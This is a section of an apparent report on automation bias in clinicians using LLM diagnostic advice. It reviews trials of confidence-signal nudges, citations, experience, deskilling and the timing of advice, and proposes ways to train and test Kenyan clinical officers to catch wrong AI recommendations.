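A doctor who is sceptical of AI in general still has to work out which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a nudge could help, in this case an on-screen display meant to direct doctors' attention without restricting their choices. Seventy-two doctors with AI training judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, but only one group saw the nudge.

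The registry entry of the same name, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the display. The top showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation had a coloured signal beside it, based on the average confidence of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The signal was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green signal came with a standard safety warning.

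Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score does not show whether they rejected more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. The invented examples below would all produce the same result in the trial but very different results in a clinic where 4.2% of advice is wrong.

| Change in score when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average change in the trial | Average change in the clinic |
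|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.6 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.9 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

In the second row, the nudge makes doctors better at catching errors but too suspicious of correct advice. That works well when half the advice is wrong, but badly when nearly all of it is right. The third row is also possible, because a green or orange signal might have encouraged doctors to accept good advice. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across the colours, which would help, but only separate results for right and wrong advice can show which of these effects occurred.

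Errors may also have been easier for the signal to detect in the trial than they would be in practice. A language model can probably recognise an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one it would make itself, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's advice. The models also cannot account for information the clinician has not typed. If the officer's notes do not mention that a two-year-old cannot drink, all three models could rate home treatment as appropriate, and a green signal would make the wrong advice more persuasive.

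*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they followed 77% of its correct recommendations and rejected 35% of its incorrect ones. When they did not think so, they followed 34% and rejected 92%. A convincing citation went with a much higher *F* (right advice followed) and a much lower *R* (wrong advice rejected). The citation may not have caused all of the difference, because physicians who had already decided to accept an answer may have been more inclined to think the source supported it.

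In Kiambu, NCDAI looks up reference material before it answers. Officers there would need practice in opening a source and checking that it applies to the patient, because a reference is only weak evidence that the advice is right.

### How much experience protects

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which used a simulated AI, is still the clearest evidence on experience. The table shows the share of mammograms that the experiment's 27 radiologists rated correctly, as reported by Sánchez.

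| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Differences appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and the moderately experienced readers then did little better than the beginners. If a clinic's software is usually right, a new officer and a veteran may likewise have similar results for months, and the manager will not know which of them could catch a serious error.

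A newer simulation with 20 radiology residents had a similar result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. The sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves. Neither study separates years of practice from the knowledge people gain in those years, so neither shows how much a short course could achieve.

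### Could AI weaken the skills needed to override it?

An officer who relies on software for long enough may become worse at working without it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the study covered only examinations done without it.

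In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use the software, so a loss of skill is only one possible explanation. If doctors began to reserve the software for patients they considered high-risk, examinations done without it would find fewer adenomas even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Seasonal differences or a longer-term trend could also have contributed. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, so it cannot show whether a decline would last.

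Clinical officers' work differs from searching a moving image, and Penda's data are more encouraging because officers' first entries triggered fewer red alerts over time, though nobody tested those officers without the tool. Officers need unaided skill to work when the internet fails and to notice when a green tick is wrong. If that skill declined, *R* could fall even while the clinic's overall error rate improved.

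### What carries over to clinical officers

Clinical officers are probably more vulnerable to wrong advice than the Pakistani doctors were, because their training is shorter and many have no colleague to ask for a second opinion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Both findings apply to an officer alone in a dispensary without a laboratory, who is not a specialist and has few ways to check the advice.

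The doctors' working conditions were also easier. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the 11-minute median consultation in the Nairobi trial. But the history, examination findings and initial test results were already on the page, so they could spend all of it thinking. An officer has to gather that information within the 11 minutes, while other patients wait.

Two differences favour the officers. They can examine the patient again or ask another question, which is impossible with a vignette. They have also shown little sign of accepting everything the AI recommends, since Penda's officers left much helpful advice unused. The size of the loss in Pakistan is therefore a poor estimate for Kenya. The finding that telling people about AI's limits does not make them reliable at catching its errors is more likely to hold in both countries.

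Officers also need clinical knowledge to catch errors. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. At Penda, AI Consult missed a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. An officer who does not know that the drug is unsafe will not catch the error either, however sceptical they are of software. Some of the 20 hours might be better spent on dangerous drugs and danger signs than on writing prompts, especially as officers using version 2 of AI Consult do not write any.

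Twenty hours of training is two and a half eight-hour shifts. For the 103 officers in the Nairobi trial, that comes to about 258 shifts, or over 10,000 consultations at 40 a shift. Before paying for such a course, a clinic network would want to know which parts of it improve officers' decisions.

### Practice on wrong advice

The most obvious exercise is to give officers sound and unsound recommendations without saying which is which, then go through the answers. Unsafe recommendations are rare among real alerts, so trainers would need to include far more errors than officers see at work. They should tell officers this, because someone who leaves a course in which half the advice was wrong may start rejecting good advice in the clinic.

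The cases should also include the errors officers are most likely to miss, since catching an absurd drug dose would be much less useful practice. Many of the serious failures in the 2024 Penda review involved advice that endorsed an officer's own mistake or left something out. In an exercise, officers could therefore write a plan before seeing the software approve a bad one, or see a green tick beside an incomplete diagnosis.

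The Pakistani course included hands-on practice in evaluating output, but no trial described here compares people with and without such practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with an AI chatbot. The pilot suggests that this format is practical, but does not show that students would catch more errors later.

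A clinic network could test the exercise by training a random half of its officers first. All the officers would then judge the same 20 cases, ten with wrong advice. By a rough calculation, a test with 50 officers in each group could detect a difference of about ten percentage points in *R*. The other ten cases would show whether *F* had fallen. A second round some months later would show whether the benefit lasted.

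### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tested whether it matters when clinicians see AI advice, though not with clinical officers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when shown first.

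The benefit of judging first may not show in overall performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first also protects only partly against wrong advice. The pathologists in the time-pressure experiment had judged every image alone two weeks earlier but still abandoned some correct estimates when the advice was wrong.

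AI Consult already partly follows this order, because it checks a diagnosis after the officer enters one. But its earlier checks run on the complaint and clinical notes, when the officer may still be deciding what is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based tool that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and also reported a sign of overreliance. Penda could ask officers to enter a provisional diagnosis before showing them any diagnostic advice, which would add little typing. Urgent warnings should still appear at once.

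However, officers who have committed to a diagnosis may be slower to accept a good correction, and most officers who requested advice in 2024 changed nothing afterwards. A trial would have to measure how often officers reject bad advice and how often they accept good corrections before anyone could recommend the change.

### Feedback on overrides

None of the trials here tested telling officers which of their overrides were sound. Such feedback would differ from Penda's rankings by unresolved alerts. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override AI and auditing their unaided competence, but he says both ideas still need evaluation.

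Feedback would have to cover the advice officers followed as well as the advice they rejected. In the mid-2025 alert review, 17 of the 232 alerts that officers rejected were unsafe, as were 25 of the 768 that they followed at least in part. A reviewer would have to read about 14 rejected alerts to find an unsafe one, and about 31 followed alerts to find another. Reviewing only the rejections would take less work, but officers would not learn about the unsafe advice they had followed.

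Clinics could gather information that the notes lack by phoning patients, as researchers did in the Nairobi trial, and tell the officer who saw each patient what they learn. An officer who sent a child home against the software's advice would at least find out if the child later went to hospital, though a good outcome would be weaker evidence about whether the decision was right.

Audits of officers' unaided skill are harder to arrange on the job. Penda has run AI Consult in shadow mode, which hides its alerts from officers. This would let managers see how officers decide without them, but hiding a correct warning could harm a patient. Written cases with the AI's answer hidden would test much of the same skill without that risk.
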